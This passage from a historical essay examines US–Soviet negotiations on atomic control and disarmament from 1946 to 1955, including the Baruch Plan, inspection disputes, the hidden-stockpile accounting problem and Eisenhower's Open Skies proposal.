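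The American delegation also distrusted the wider disarmament proposal because it feared that tying atomic controls to talks about armies and navies could delay the controls for years. A proposed census of all armaments might also have forced the United States to reveal how many bombs it had. On 14 December a committee of the General Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution on reducing armaments that contained most of Molotov's wording. The resolution urged the Security Council to speed up its work but did not set up any inspection.

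### The vote of December 1946

Baruch pressed the UNAEC to send a report to the Security Council by the end of the year. On 5 December he submitted the conclusions and recommendations he wanted the report to include. Gromyko sent the full text to Moscow in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (Gromyko, 1946).

In his text, Baruch replied directly to the Soviet draft convention. He agreed that states should outlaw the production, possession and use of atomic weapons, but argued that a ban alone could neither keep atomic energy peaceful nor protect states that complied, so it had to be part of a single treaty that also set up the control system. The plan did contain a prohibition, which would come together with the controls, although the Department of Energy historians say the Soviet Union abstained in the final vote because the plan did not prohibit the bomb.

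The text also gave the UNAEC, where no country had a veto, the power to decide when one stage had ended and the next could begin. Baruch had left this question open in June. For Moscow this was hardly an improvement, because the majority that decided when the United States had to give up its bombs would consist mostly of American allies.

Several of those allies asked Baruch to soften his demand on the veto. General Andrew McNaughton of Canada repeated Acheson's objection that using force against a great power would mean war under any voting rule. Quo, the Chinese delegate, promised to vote for the American text but thought a unanimous decision might be desirable. Baruch answered that states would give up the veto for offences the treaty defined in advance and keep it for those nobody had foreseen. Shils reports that this did not impress the French and Canadian delegates.

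The UNAEC adopted the report on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Sir Alexander Cadogan, the British delegate, said that day that he had hoped different wording on the veto might win unanimous acceptance. Unanimity would have had limited value, since the Soviet Union had not accepted the control system either. But the United States had given up a chance to learn how much of the plan Moscow would oppose once the veto was no longer in dispute.

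The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union did have a veto. Baruch and his staff resigned soon afterwards. In March 1947 the Council sent the matter back to the UNAEC and asked for a second report.

### The Soviet control proposals of June 1947

In February 1947 Gromyko proposed twelve amendments to the UNAEC's first report. One called for an international body to inspect, supervise and manage all existing plants that produced atomic explosives, as soon as a treaty came into force. The commission's majority took this as a sign that Moscow might accept international management. But the only plants of this kind that the UNAEC knew of were American, so the amendment would have put Oak Ridge and Hanford under international managers, while the Soviet Union had nothing comparable to hand over.

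Even this did not last. On 5 March Gromyko called international ownership and management "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", and ten days later he revised his amendment. He still accepted inspection in principle, but would not say whether inspectors could look for secret plants. When delegates asked whether the inspectors would be of different nationalities, he said only that they would be "under international authority". He agreed under further pressure to accept a written question, but when it came four days later he called it out of order. Shils believed that Gromyko was waiting for instructions.

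The Soviet Union finally presented its own control system on 11 June 1947. States would keep their mines and plants, and an international commission would check them. The commission could:

- inspect declared plants periodically, and carry out special investigations where it suspected a violation;
- check each plant's accounts against the material it actually held;
- set technical rules for the plants and request information from governments;
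- make recommendations to the Security Council.

This was a real advance on June 1946, when Moscow had offered only a committee. But it was close to the system of national plants and foreign inspectors that Lilienthal's consultants had rejected, and Gromyko gave no reasons for thinking them wrong. He still wanted a separate treaty banning the weapons to come first.

In August the British delegation sent Gromyko written questions, and his answers revealed the main weakness of the Soviet proposals. Inspectors would normally visit only the plants that a government had declared. They could open a special investigation if a government's reports looked suspicious, if the accounts did not match the stocks, or if inspectors reported suspicious activity. But a state with a secret reactor would leave it out of its reports and accounts, so inspectors would have no reason to investigate. The majority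 concluded that the proposals "virtually ignored" undeclared plants.

Accounting was unreliable even at declared plants, because nobody could measure exactly how much material went in, came out or stuck to the equipment. If a plant processed 600 kilograms of plutonium a year and its staff could measure the flow to within one per cent, six kilograms, about as much as the Nagasaki bomb contained, could disappear without showing up in the accounts. The majority therefore wanted inspectors to stay in the plants permanently, or preferably to run them. Gromyko said that periodic visits need not come at fixed intervals, but in 1948 he rejected continuous inspection as management under another name.

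The two sides also disagreed about what it meant to destroy a bomb. The first UNAEC report used the term "disposal", which meant dismantling the mechanism and using the nuclear fuel for peaceful purposes. A Soviet amendment replaced this with "destruction" and did not mention the fuel, although the Soviet delegation agreed that the fuel should not be destroyed. The American delegate replied that the fuel was the real danger, since any state that held it could build another bomb. His Soviet counterpart refused to discuss control of the fuel separately from destruction of the weapons, and the delegates could not agree on a definition of "destruction".

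The majority made some concessions of its own in the UNAEC's second report, in September 1947. The Authority would own uranium and atomic plants as a trustee for all the member states, and the treaty would limit what it could do with them. The report contained 21 proposals on inspectors' rights, including rules on when they would need a warrant from a national or international court, and it put tighter limits on searches from the air. Shils considered these limits the majority's most serious attempt to meet Soviet fears. The main Soviet objections remained, because the Authority would still run the industry and the United States would still disarm last.

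Ten members approved the second report. Poland abstained, and the Soviet Union this time voted against it. In August, shortly before the vote, Gromyko had asked the UNAEC to go through the points on which the two sides agreed. The other members, who had heard him deny that any such points existed, instead adopted a Canadian resolution that called the Soviet proposals an inadequate basis for control. Shils thought this was a mistake because the majority would have lost little by taking up Gromyko's request, though he did not expect it to lead anywhere.

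### Quotas, deadlock and the Soviet bomb

One idea in the second report did interest Moscow. The majority proposed that the treaty set each country's share, or quota, of atomic plants and stocks of dangerous material, so that no country could gain a military advantage by seizing those on its territory. A quota would have protected the Soviet Union from an unfriendly Authority that built all the reactors elsewhere, but it would also have limited the Soviet atomic industry.

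Gromyko spoke favourably of quotas in August and September 1947, though he left them out of his written answers to the British. A year later, the *Draft Directive on the Establishment of a Quota System for Atomic Production* (1948), which bears the handwritten word "approved", told the Soviet delegation not to refuse to discuss quotas for mining and production, but added that discussing them did not mean accepting them. According to the Wilson Center summary, Moscow saw no use in quotas unless states also banned atomic weapons. The directive is good evidence that, at least by the autumn of 1948, Gromyko's earlier interest should not be treated as an offer.

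By then the UNAEC had stopped work. In the spring of 1948 its majority declared that the Soviet proposals ignored existing technical knowledge and that further discussion of them would serve no purpose. In its third report, in May, the commission announced a deadlock and asked for the talks to be suspended. Shils found that after almost two years the two sides agreed only that an international agency with an international staff should exercise some kind of control, and that no state should have atomic bombs.

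That summer, the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have approved the three reports. Its allies blamed the Americans for the breakdown. Dmitry Manuilsky, the Ukrainian delegate, told the Council that the proposal to suspend the UNAEC would wreck the General Assembly's resolutions against atomic weapons, according to the United Nations record.

In the autumn the Soviet delegation made a further concession, offering to bring a ban and a control treaty into force at the same time instead of insisting on the ban first. But it still wanted the controls of June 1947, so the Americans would have destroyed their bombs in return for inspections they did not trust. On 4 November 1948 the General Assembly approved the majority plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions. The vote was not binding, and Wu considers it more valuable as propaganda than as a step towards agreement.

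The Assembly also asked the UNAEC's six permanent members (the five great powers and Canada) to look for common ground in private. They first met on 9 August 1949, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. Twenty days later the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. The six had still not reached agreement when they approved the United Nations' *Interim Report on the Consultations of the Six Permanent Members* (1949) on 24 October, and the Assembly suspended the talks in November.

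The Soviet atomic test of 1949 ended the American monopoly, which both sides had been bargaining over since 1946. It also made any later scheme harder to verify. Shils had warned in 1948 that the longer states mined and processed uranium outside international control, the less anyone could be sure that they had handed all of it over. By the end of 1949, two countries had made plutonium that no outside inspector had measured.

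### Whether a bargain was available

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Stalin wanted his own bomb. Many American officials saw the American bomb as a necessary counterweight to the Soviet army. Any sequence of stages towards international control favoured one side, and inspection thorough enough to satisfy Washington would have shown American bombers where to find Soviet atomic plants. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have changed the result.

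Zaidi and Dafoe rely for the Soviet side on two histories in particular, Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* and Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko's *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*. Both books support the view that Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb after August 1945. They also cite Craig and Radchenko for the judgement that Moscow never expected anyone to accept Gromyko's proposal. On this reading, the Soviet government made the proposal for propaganda, and perhaps to learn more about the American programme.

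About forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up making his own bomb, and that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". Holloway quotes the remark from a biography by Gromyko's son.

The second half of Gromyko's remark suggests that Stalin refused partly because he expected the Americans to keep their bombs. A believable American promise to destroy them by a fixed date would have answered that objection, but the timing of the Soviet bomb programme is evidence that it would not have changed his decision. Stalin's crash programme was already ten months old when Baruch spoke, and there is no sign that he slowed it during the talks. American disarmament would also not have removed his objection to foreign inspectors, who would have seen how weak the war had left his country.

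Shils made the best contemporary case for a fairer offer. He argued that the United States could have made several concessions without giving up much, and that nobody could know whether the Soviet refusal was final until it had tried them. He did not claim that a fairer offer would have succeeded. He thought Washington should have dropped its demand on the veto and could also have offered a treaty against using atomic weapons, modeled on the existing ban on poison gas, which let states keep stocks and continue research.

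His most important suggestion was to compress the timetable of stages so that the Americans gave up their bombs while other countries were coming under control. The Soviet Union would then not spend years under inspection facing an armed United States. He blamed the American delegation and its allies for never trying to work out such a timetable. The United States might, for instance, have stopped making bombs the day inspectors entered Soviet plants, then dismantled a fixed number each time the inspectors completed a stage. It would then have kept some bombs until the inspectors had done most of their work.

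Wu describes two other possible openings. During the argument over the first report, Gromyko accepted that the control body could decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Bechhoefer thought the Americans should have asked him which cases he meant, because this would have moved the argument from the Security Council's veto to the less sensitive question of the inspectors' powers. The historian Joseph Lieberman suggested a larger trade, in which the United States would have recognised eastern Europe as a Soviet sphere of influence in return for Moscow admitting inspectors. Wu considers this impossible to prove or disprove. Zaidi and Dafoe also include greater American acceptance of Soviet expansion among the changes that might have made control possible, but they consider all of these changes unlikely.

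The archives show that Stalin treated the bomb as urgent from Hiroshima onward, which weakens part of Shils's argument. Shils thought Gromyko's statements were contradictory because Soviet leaders did not understand how important the bomb was and so had not thought through their policy. The delays and reversals he took for confusion look more like attempts to gain time to build a bomb, although badly briefed diplomats may also explain some of them.

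His case for making the offer still holds after this correction, because it never depended on Stalin's being likely to accept. The United States would have lost almost nothing by conceding on the veto. A shorter timetable was riskier, since the Soviet army would have kept its advantage in Europe as the United States gave up its bombs, and a ban on use would have weakened the American deterrent immediately. On balance, the evidence suggests that Stalin would have refused any scheme that stopped him from building a bomb. The United States never tested this, so it shares responsibility for how little anyone learned from three years of talks.

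Some of the evidence that might settle the matter is missing. Most of the published cables date from the last three months of 1946, after Gromyko had made his proposal and rejected Baruch's. In them Stalin and Molotov discuss wording and tactics, but not what they would have wanted in return for admitting inspectors. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that historians have written much less about Soviet than American policy in these years. Gromyko had carried out Stalin's policy himself, and he gave his judgement of Stalin decades later.

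It is also unclear whether the Senate would have ratified a treaty with dates for American disarmament, since Washington never drafted one for it to debate or vote on. Shils suspected that by 1948 Americans distrusted the Soviet Union so much that they might have rejected their own plan if Moscow had accepted it.

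## Disarmament packages and the hidden-stockpile problem, 1950–1955

After August 1949 each side had nuclear weapons that the other could not count. By the Department of Energy's figures, the American stockpile grew from 50 weapons at the end of 1948 to 2,422 at the end of 1955. The Soviet stockpile was smaller, but no outsider knew by how much.

The weapons also became far more powerful. In a thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, a fission explosion sets off a second charge in which hydrogen nuclei fuse, and designers can make that charge very large. The United States tested its first full-scale design in November 1952. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. On 1 March 1954 an American test in the Pacific released about a thousand times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, and radioactive ash fell on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

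Both sides now had weapons to give up and secrets to protect. Inspectors would also have to be more thorough than would have been necessary in 1946, because a few hidden hydrogen bombs could destroy a country's largest cities.

### One commission for all weapons

Until 1952 the United Nations discussed atomic weapons in the UNAEC and all other weapons in a separate Commission for Conventional Armaments. The Soviet Union wanted to combine the two subjects. In 1949 the Soviet delegate, Yakov Malik, accused a Western colleague in the Security Council of separating them. According to the United Nations record, the colleague replied that the General Assembly had made the division and he was only following it.

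After the Soviet test, Western governments came to accept negotiating nuclear and conventional disarmament together. They still relied on the bomb to offset the Soviet army, which looked more dangerous once the Korean War began in June 1950. Cutting armies alone, however, would have left the United States with its large nuclear lead. Neither side would give up its advantage unless the other did so at about the same time, and a single negotiation at least made that exchange possible.

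In October 1950 Truman suggested merging the two commissions. A year later the United States, Britain and France proposed that states disclose all their forces, including atomic weapons, in stages that inspectors would verify. The Soviet Union rejected this and again asked for a ban. On 11 January 1952 the General Assembly created a single Disarmament Commission, with the same twelve seats as the UNAEC. The next day the Soviet delegation repeated its 1948 offer to let a ban and international control take effect together, but added that the controllers must not interfere in any country's domestic affairs.

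The merger formally linked nuclear and conventional disarmament, so a disagreement about the size of armies could now hold up a ban on nuclear bombs, and vice versa. Selwyn Lloyd, the British Minister of State, told Parliament in June 1954 that his government insisted as a point of principle on a plan covering both kinds of weapons, according to Hansard (1954), the official record of debates.

In April 1954 Britain proposed that the UN Disarmament Commission set up a smaller group to look for a solution in private. The *Fourth Report of the Disarmament Commission* (1954) lists the members as the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. The Soviet delegate tried to add communist China, Czechoslovakia and India, since he would otherwise face four Western governments alone. The commission rejected his amendment by ten votes to one and created the subcommittee on 19 April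 by nine votes to one. Its members met in private, but they knew the full record would eventually become public, so they still had reason to address an outside audience.

India, which had no seat on the subcommittee, asked it to consider a much narrower proposal, a "standstill agreement" on nuclear tests while the powers went on arguing about production and stockpiles. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru had proposed this in a speech on 2 April. In June the Labour MP Christopher Mayhew argued for it in the Commons, saying that nobody could keep a large explosion secret, so a test ban might be uniquely easy to enforce. Lloyd called it a matter of detail and doubted that a ban on big explosions would stop other kinds of experiment. A test ban was a partial measure, and for the time being the British government wanted a comprehensive scheme.

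### The Anglo-French memorandum of June 1954

The subcommittee held nineteen meetings at Lancaster House in London between 13 May and 22 June. On 11 June the British and French delegates presented a memorandum on staging, which the British called phasing. Lloyd described three phases to Parliament.

| Phase | Armies and conventional weapons | Nuclear weapons | Control organ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No cuts yet | No change | States set it up and its inspectors take their places |
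| 2 | States make half of the agreed cuts | States stop making them | Supervises, and decides when phase 3 begins |
| 3 | States make the other half | States eliminate them all | Supervises |

The phasing gave each side a concession before disarmament was complete. American bomb factories would already have stopped by the time the Soviet Union had made half of its conventional cuts. But the United States would keep its existing bombs longer than the table suggests. Anthony Nutting, the British delegate, explained a year later that under the memorandum, final elimination would start only after states had finished all the conventional cuts.

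The Anglo-French memorandum kept several American demands of 1946. Inspectors had to be in position and equipped when any ban or reduction began. The control organ would regulate the timetable and have a rapid means of enforcement that no state could veto. The memorandum left for later agreement how far states would cut their armies and exactly what powers the control organ would have.

The Soviet delegate refused to discuss the details until the West accepted an immediate, unsupervised ban on using nuclear weapons. He proposed that the great powers would then agree to abolish the weapons and cut their forces by a third, both taking effect upon the "establishment" of a control organ. Lloyd told Parliament that by "establishment" the delegate meant only that states would begin to negotiate the organ's powers. States would therefore have started to disarm before any inspector had the power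 to enter a plant.

A cut of one third for everyone also favoured the largest army, because an army twice the size of its rival's would still be twice the size afterwards. Western governments therefore wanted fixed ceilings, which would force the largest armies to shrink the most.

### The Soviet proposal of 10 May 1955

On 30 September 1954 Andrei Vyshinsky told the General Assembly that the Soviet Union would accept the Anglo-French memorandum as the basis for a treaty. *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965) dates the change in Soviet policy from this speech, because Moscow had for years demanded a nuclear ban that did not depend on agreement about armies or inspection. Western diplomats doubted that Vyshinsky had accepted the memorandum's rule that no cuts could begin until the control organ was ready.

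The Soviet government then appeared to withdraw the concession. On 18 February 1955 its news agency, TASS, published a call to destroy all nuclear stocks immediately and freeze armies at their 1 January size. The freeze would have preserved the Soviet lead in soldiers and prevented West Germany from raising the army its allies wanted. Gromyko pressed these demands when the subcommittee met a week later, but on 11 March he returned to the Anglo-French memorandum.

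By then the two sides disagreed mainly about numbers, timing and inspectors. The table follows Clemens and Griffiths and adds the terms the Soviet Union offered on 10 May.

| Issue | Western position, spring 1955 | Soviet position, March 1955 | Soviet proposal, 10 May 1955 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | 1 to 1.5 million each for the United States, Soviet Union and China; 650,000 each for Britain and France | A cut of one third for all five | The Western ceilings |
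| Start of nuclear abolition | After all conventional cuts; from 19 April, Britain and France offered three-quarters | At the start of the second stage of cuts | After three-quarters of the cuts |
| Control organ | One, with growing powers | A temporary one, then a permanent one | One, with growing powers |
| Start of the next stage | When the control organ reports that it is ready | On fixed dates, 6 to 12 months apart | On fixed dates, a year apart |
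| Inspectors' access | Wherever their duties require | Only to places that the treaty makes subject to control | Largely unchanged |

The three-quarters figure was a compromise midway between the two sides' positions. Suppose a country with 5.5 million soldiers had to cut its forces to 1.5 million. Under the 1954 memorandum, it would discharge all 4 million before nuclear elimination began. Under the Soviet terms of March, elimination would begin halfway through the cuts, with 3.5 million soldiers still in uniform. Under the three-quarters figure, 2.5 million would remain when elimination began.

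Britain and France offered this compromise on condition that the parties agreed on deep cuts and an effective system of control. According to Clemens and Griffiths, the United States and Canada withheld their approval until they had seen the Soviet reply. Gromyko's delegation criticised the offer for several weeks and then accepted it on 10 May. The Soviet Union had thus agreed to a date for nuclear disarmament that the United States had never formally approved.

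The French delegate, Jules Moch, called the Soviet move historic but added that "the whole thing looks too good to be true". James Wadsworth, for the United States, was "gratified" that Moscow had accepted so many Western ideas. Nutting told Parliament in June that the change was an important step forward, but that he could not yet tell whether the control organ would have enough power to guarantee that states complied (Hansard (1955)).

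The Soviet proposal also contained several demands and offers that did not come from the West:

- states would stop nuclear tests in the first stage, under an international commission, which no great power had proposed before;
- they would close all their military bases on foreign soil during 1956 and 1957;
- a world conference in early 1956 would settle many of the details, including the size of smaller countries' armies;
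- the Security Council, with its veto, would handle all violations.

For the first stage, Moscow offered control posts at large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields. Inspectors there would look for the build-up of troops and equipment that precedes a large invasion. The posts could give warning of an attack without letting foreigners into factories, which made them easier for a secretive government to accept. They would have been much less useful for warning of a bomber attack from an airfield without a post, and they could not have detected plutonium stored in a vault.

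Soviet leaders offered posts before factory inspections because, they argued in a separate section of the proposal, states distrusted one another too much to open their industry to foreigners. They also conceded that there were "possibilities beyond the reach of international control" for making atomic and hydrogen weapons in secret, and said a treaty that promised to prevent this would "create a false sense of security". The next day, Premier Nikolai Bulganin told the Soviet Union's allies that it was "possible to have controllers, but not to exert control".

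Western governments had warned about hidden weapons for years. The Soviet Union now agreed with them, but still proposed to abolish every nuclear weapon by the end of 1957. Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths (1965), in *Soviet Interests in Arms Control and Disarmament*, call this an "inner contradiction". They read the proposal as implying that political settlements and control posts would build enough trust for states either to allow full inspection or, more probably, to do without it.

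### How much material inspectors could lose

The hidden-stockpile problem is that inspectors cannot prove that a state is not hiding weapons or fissile material it made before they arrived. They can watch a working reactor and measure its output, but for earlier years they have only the state's own records, its old equipment and the memories of its staff.

Suppose a state has made 2,000 kilograms of plutonium, and inspectors can reconstruct its past production to within 5 per cent. Then 100 kilograms could be missing without contradicting the records. At six kilograms a bomb, that is enough for 16 bombs. As solid metal it would occupy only about five litres, although the state would have to store it in separate pieces to prevent a chain reaction.

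The error grows as long as the plants run. If the same state makes 500 kilograms a year and its records are always accurate to within 5 per cent, each year adds up to 25 kilograms to the amount that inspectors cannot account for.

| Years of production | Plutonium made (kg) | Unaccounted for at 5 per cent (kg) | Bombs at 6 kg each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 25 | 4 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 50 | 8 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 100 | 16 |
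| 8 | 4,000 | 200 | 33 |

This assumes that the errors all run in the same direction, for example because a plant used the same faulty measurement method throughout. If each year's error were random and independent of the others, some would cancel out, and the total error would grow only with the square root of the number of years. After four years, 50 kilograms would be in doubt, enough for eight bombs.

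Both calculations also assume honest bookkeeping. A government that planned to cheat could record less than it produced, and the difference could be much larger than any measurement error. Inspectors could compare the books with other evidence, such as how much uranium the mines had delivered and how much heat the reactors had generated, but the same government would have kept those records too.

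A halt in production stops the doubt about hidden stockpiles from growing but does not reduce it. This is why the failure of 1946 did so much harm. When the Labour MP Philip Noel-Baker asked in June 1954 whether states could still abolish these weapons in practice, Lloyd conceded that a ban had become "very much more difficult" to enforce than it would have been if states had accepted the Baruch Plan. He nevertheless said that Britain would write its proposals into a treaty.

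The danger of 16 hidden bombs depends on how many the other side has kept. If everyone else has disarmed, the state hiding them is the world's only nuclear power. If its rival still has 2,000 bombs, the hidden 16 make little difference. The hidden-stockpile problem is worst under complete abolition, the aim both sides had professed since 1946, and much less serious under an agreement that leaves each side with a large arsenal.

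### The American reservation of September 1955

The United States was already reviewing its disarmament policy when the Soviet proposal arrived. After a National Security Council meeting in February 1955, President Eisenhower had appointed Harold Stassen, a former governor of Minnesota, to re-examine the whole policy. American delegates therefore spent the spring defending positions that their government might soon abandon.

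Stassen presented his conclusions to the council on 26 May, sixteen days after the Soviet offer. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records his view that the United States "should no longer propose the elimination of nuclear weapons". He suggested levelling off both sides' means of delivery, such as bombers, and using inspection to warn of a surprise attack. Eisenhower substantially agreed that trying to abolish or ban the weapons had little chance of removing the danger. He wanted international controllers to be able to examine planes, submarines and missiles, and to place radar in any country.

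Stassen also told the council that the United States would keep its large nuclear arsenal for the first five or ten years, so it need not worry much if the Soviets passed a few bombs to China. This arsenal was his answer to the problem of hidden weapons. The council made no final decision that day and sent the plan to the departments for study.

The Western members had meanwhile adjourned the subcommittee on 18 May, against Soviet wishes, to wait for the July summit in Geneva. There Bulganin presented a revised offer, which dropped the demand to close foreign bases, the two-year timetable and the passage on secret weapons. He added a limit of 150,000 to 200,000 soldiers for smaller powers, while NATO was planning a West German army of 500,000. The Western leaders did not respond to his disarmament terms, except to say that fixed posts were not enough to prevent surprise attack. They presented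 new ideas of their own, including Eisenhower's Open Skies.

On 6 September 1955 Stassen told the reconvened subcommittee that the United States was placing a "reservation" on every disarmament position it had taken before the summit. The United States was no longer committed to the force ceilings or the eventual abolition of nuclear weapons, both of which Moscow had accepted in May. Stassen and the other Western delegates called for more research into the difficulties of control that the Soviet government itself had described.

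Some of Washington's allies were still interested in the older approach. The annexes to the UN Disarmament Commission's *Letter dated 25 November 1955 from the Chairman of the Disarmament Commission* (1955) include French working papers on the structure and powers of a control body and on what it should inspect, and a British memorandum on the same body. In March 1956 the Soviet Union also proposed a programme without nuclear abolition. A British delegate complained that the West had always wanted abolition to come last and that dropping it did not meet the Western position (United Nations, 1956).

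### Whether Washington wanted an agreement

In *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, Evangelista (1990) argues that both sides were close to agreement on the main terms of a treaty in May 1955. Using declassified American documents, he concludes that the talks failed because the United States did not want an agreement at the time. One of these documents is a June 1955 memorandum from Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson to Eisenhower. Officials withheld much of it in 1982 and released it in full only in 1989, at Evangelista's request, so earlier historians had to judge American motives without the full text.

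Evangelista states his conclusion in terms of game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose. Many writers treat an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would rather disarm together than stay armed together, but each is tempted to cheat. In a deadlock, at least one side would rather both stay armed than both disarm. The table ranks the outcomes for the United States in each game.

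| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Only the Soviet Union disarms | Best | Best |
| Both disarm | Second | Third |
| Both stay armed | Third | Second |
| Only the United States disarms | Worst | Worst |

The difference matters because patience and reciprocity can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma but not in a deadlock. Let T be the value to a state of staying armed while its rival disarms, R the value when both disarm, and P the value when both stay armed. Suppose each side threatens to rearm permanently if the other cheats. Neither gains by cheating if it values each year at least (T − R)/(T − P) times as much as the year before. With T = 4, R = 3 and P = 2, that threshold is one half. In a deadlock, where each side prefers that both stay armed, R = 2 and P = 3, and the threshold is 2. No state values next year twice as much as this one, so the threat to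 rearm cannot sustain the agreement.

Evangelista uses this case to argue against two theories of cooperation. Tit-for-tat, in which each side copies the other's last move, treats a government as a single actor and so leaves out domestic pressure to build weapons. GRIT recommends small unilateral concessions to overcome an opponent's mistrust. But if American leaders did not want the treaty, Soviet concessions could not have won them over by reducing their mistrust.

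The events of 1955 fit his account well. Washington withdrew from terms that Western governments had themselves proposed, after Moscow had accepted several of them. If inspection had been the only obstacle, American delegates could have spent the summer asking which factories the Soviet Union would open. Bloomfield and colleagues had reached a similar view in a 1965 study funded by the American government. They found that the West had explored neither the possibilities nor the ambiguities of the May proposal, so nobody learned how far Moscow would go.

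Still, there were good reasons to refuse the Soviet offer as it stood. Inspectors could enter only the places the treaty made subject to control, and Moscow had not specified which ones. The stages would advance by the calendar even if the inspectors were not ready. A permanent member of the Security Council could veto action against its own violations. Closing foreign bases would have sent American forces back across the Atlantic, while Soviet troops who went home would still have been within reach of western Europe by land. Bloomfield and colleagues also thought it possible that Soviet leaders never meant to carry out the proposal and mainly wanted to slow West German rearmament.

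The objection about inspection explains the US withdrawal of its earlier positions better than the objection about bases does. Bulganin dropped the demand on bases in July, along with the two-year timetable, but the United States still withdrew those positions in September. The inspection terms remained weak, and better terms might not have solved the hidden-stockpile problem.

The hidden-stockpile problem complicates the idea of deadlock. A government might prefer certain, complete disarmament to an arms race and still prefer the arms race to a treaty it could not verify. From outside, it would look exactly like a government that simply wanted to keep its bombs. If it scores complete disarmament at 3, the arms race at 2, and finding itself disarmed before a hidden Soviet arsenal at minus 20, it should refuse the treaty when it puts the chance of a hidden arsenal above about 4 per cent. These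 scores are invented, but a very low score for the worst outcome was reasonable in the age of the hydrogen bomb.

The council's minutes do not settle which description fits Eisenhower's government. They support Evangelista on abolition, since Stassen advised dropping that goal before anyone had tested the Soviet terms, and the president did not object. But they also show Eisenhower asking for wider inspection rights than Moscow had offered, in an agreement that would let both countries keep their weapons. He appears to have wanted a treaty, but a different one from what his delegates had been negotiating in London.

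## Open Skies and the inspection talks that followed, 1955–1958

President Eisenhower presented Open Skies to the Soviet, British and French leaders at Geneva on 21 July 1955, about seven weeks before the United States withdrew its earlier disarmament positions. He offered to give the Soviet Union "a complete blueprint of our military establishments" and to let Soviet aircraft photograph the United States and take the pictures home to study, provided the Soviet Union did the same in both cases. The full speech is in the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference*.

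The blueprint would have served as a declaration that the photographs could check. If an American plane had photographed an airfield missing from the Soviet blueprint, the declaration would have been false. Later flights would have shown whether bombers or troops had moved. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles described the photography in much the same way in a cable that day, *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State*.

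Open Skies would not have required the United States or the Soviet Union to give up any weapons. Eisenhower told the Geneva conference that his government knew of no inspection method that could make certain nuclear weapons had been eliminated, and that many past proposals went further than inspectors could check. He wanted the UN subcommittee to study and test inspection methods first, and states to disarm only as far as the tested system could verify.

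Since 1946 the Americans had insisted that any disarmament include inspection. Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal was a partial measure because it offered inspection but no disarmament. It belongs in this history because the American government offered it in place of the comprehensive scheme it was about to abandon. For the next three years negotiators kept returning to the question the proposal had raised, whether states that still had all their weapons would let foreigners inspect them.

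### From Quantico to Geneva

In the published text of his speech, Eisenhower spoke of "the fears and dangers of surprise attack". Americans remembered Pearl Harbor, and a similar attack with nuclear weapons could destroy most of their bombers on the ground. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records how Dulles explained the reasoning a week after the summit. He said no state would start a nuclear war unless it was certain of escaping nuclear retaliation. An attacker would lose that certainty if the victim could see the attack coming and get its bombers into the air.

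*Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) traces the idea of Open Skies to Nelson Rockefeller, a special assistant to the president, whom Eisenhower had asked for a reply to the Soviet proposal of 10 May. In June Rockefeller brought eleven specialists under the economist Walt Rostow to the Marine Corps base at Quantico, Virginia, where they spent six days discussing how to exploit the Communist bloc's weaknesses at the coming summit. They suggested, among other things, a convention that would let aircraft of any nationality fly over any country for peaceful purposes. An appendix to their report suggested mutual inspection of military installations.

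In a staff memorandum of 23 June titled *Report of the Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel*, Corso (1955) wrote that unrealistic proposals in the panel's report cancelled out most of its good suggestions. The overflight idea also competed with a plan from Stassen, who wanted an international commission to level off arms production and send inspectors to check. McDonnell thinks that Stassen's plan made mutual overflights look modest.

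By July Stassen supported the overflights too. He and Rockefeller discussed them in Paris with the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the NATO commander and the Deputy Secretary of Defense, and on 19 July the group recommended the idea to Eisenhower by telegram. They all met the president in Geneva the following evening. Livingston Merchant, a senior diplomat who was there, recalled in the State Department's *July 20, 1955* (1955) that nobody argued against the proposal and that they mainly debated whether to present it alone or as part of a general speech on disarmament. The country's senior officers were ready to let Soviet planes photograph every American base, so they must have thought the United States had little left to hide from the air.

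The group kept the plan from the British, the French and most of its own delegation. Eisenhower had mentioned to the British at breakfast on 20 July that he was willing to accept mutual overflights, but Dulles reported that the speech took them "unawares".

### What each side would have learned

Eisenhower explained at that breakfast why he thought the United States would lose nothing by the offer. The country had no Iron Curtain, he said, so the Russians already knew where its installations were and what they did. He gave the example of the Hanford plutonium works. The American government's account of the bomb project, published in 1945, contained a plan of the site that he called "a perfect bomber's map". The State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the President’s Breakfast* (1955) reports no disagreement from Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, or Harold Macmillan,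 his foreign secretary.

The Americans knew far less about the Soviet Union. Their aircraft could fly along the border, record radio signals and take photographs at an angle, but as McDonnell notes, they saw little of the interior. Open Skies would therefore have given the United States a map of Soviet bases in return for photographs of places that the Soviet Union could already find. The plan also covered only the territory of the two countries, so Soviet flights would not have seen the bases in Britain and Morocco that American bombers also used.

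This is an example of the transparency–security trade-off, in which enough access to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that make the inspected state easier to attack. For example, photographs taken to check that an airfield is quiet could also be used to plan an attack on it. In 1955 the trade-off was worse for the Soviet Union because the United States had many more nuclear weapons and long-range bombers, so it could make more use of a list of targets.

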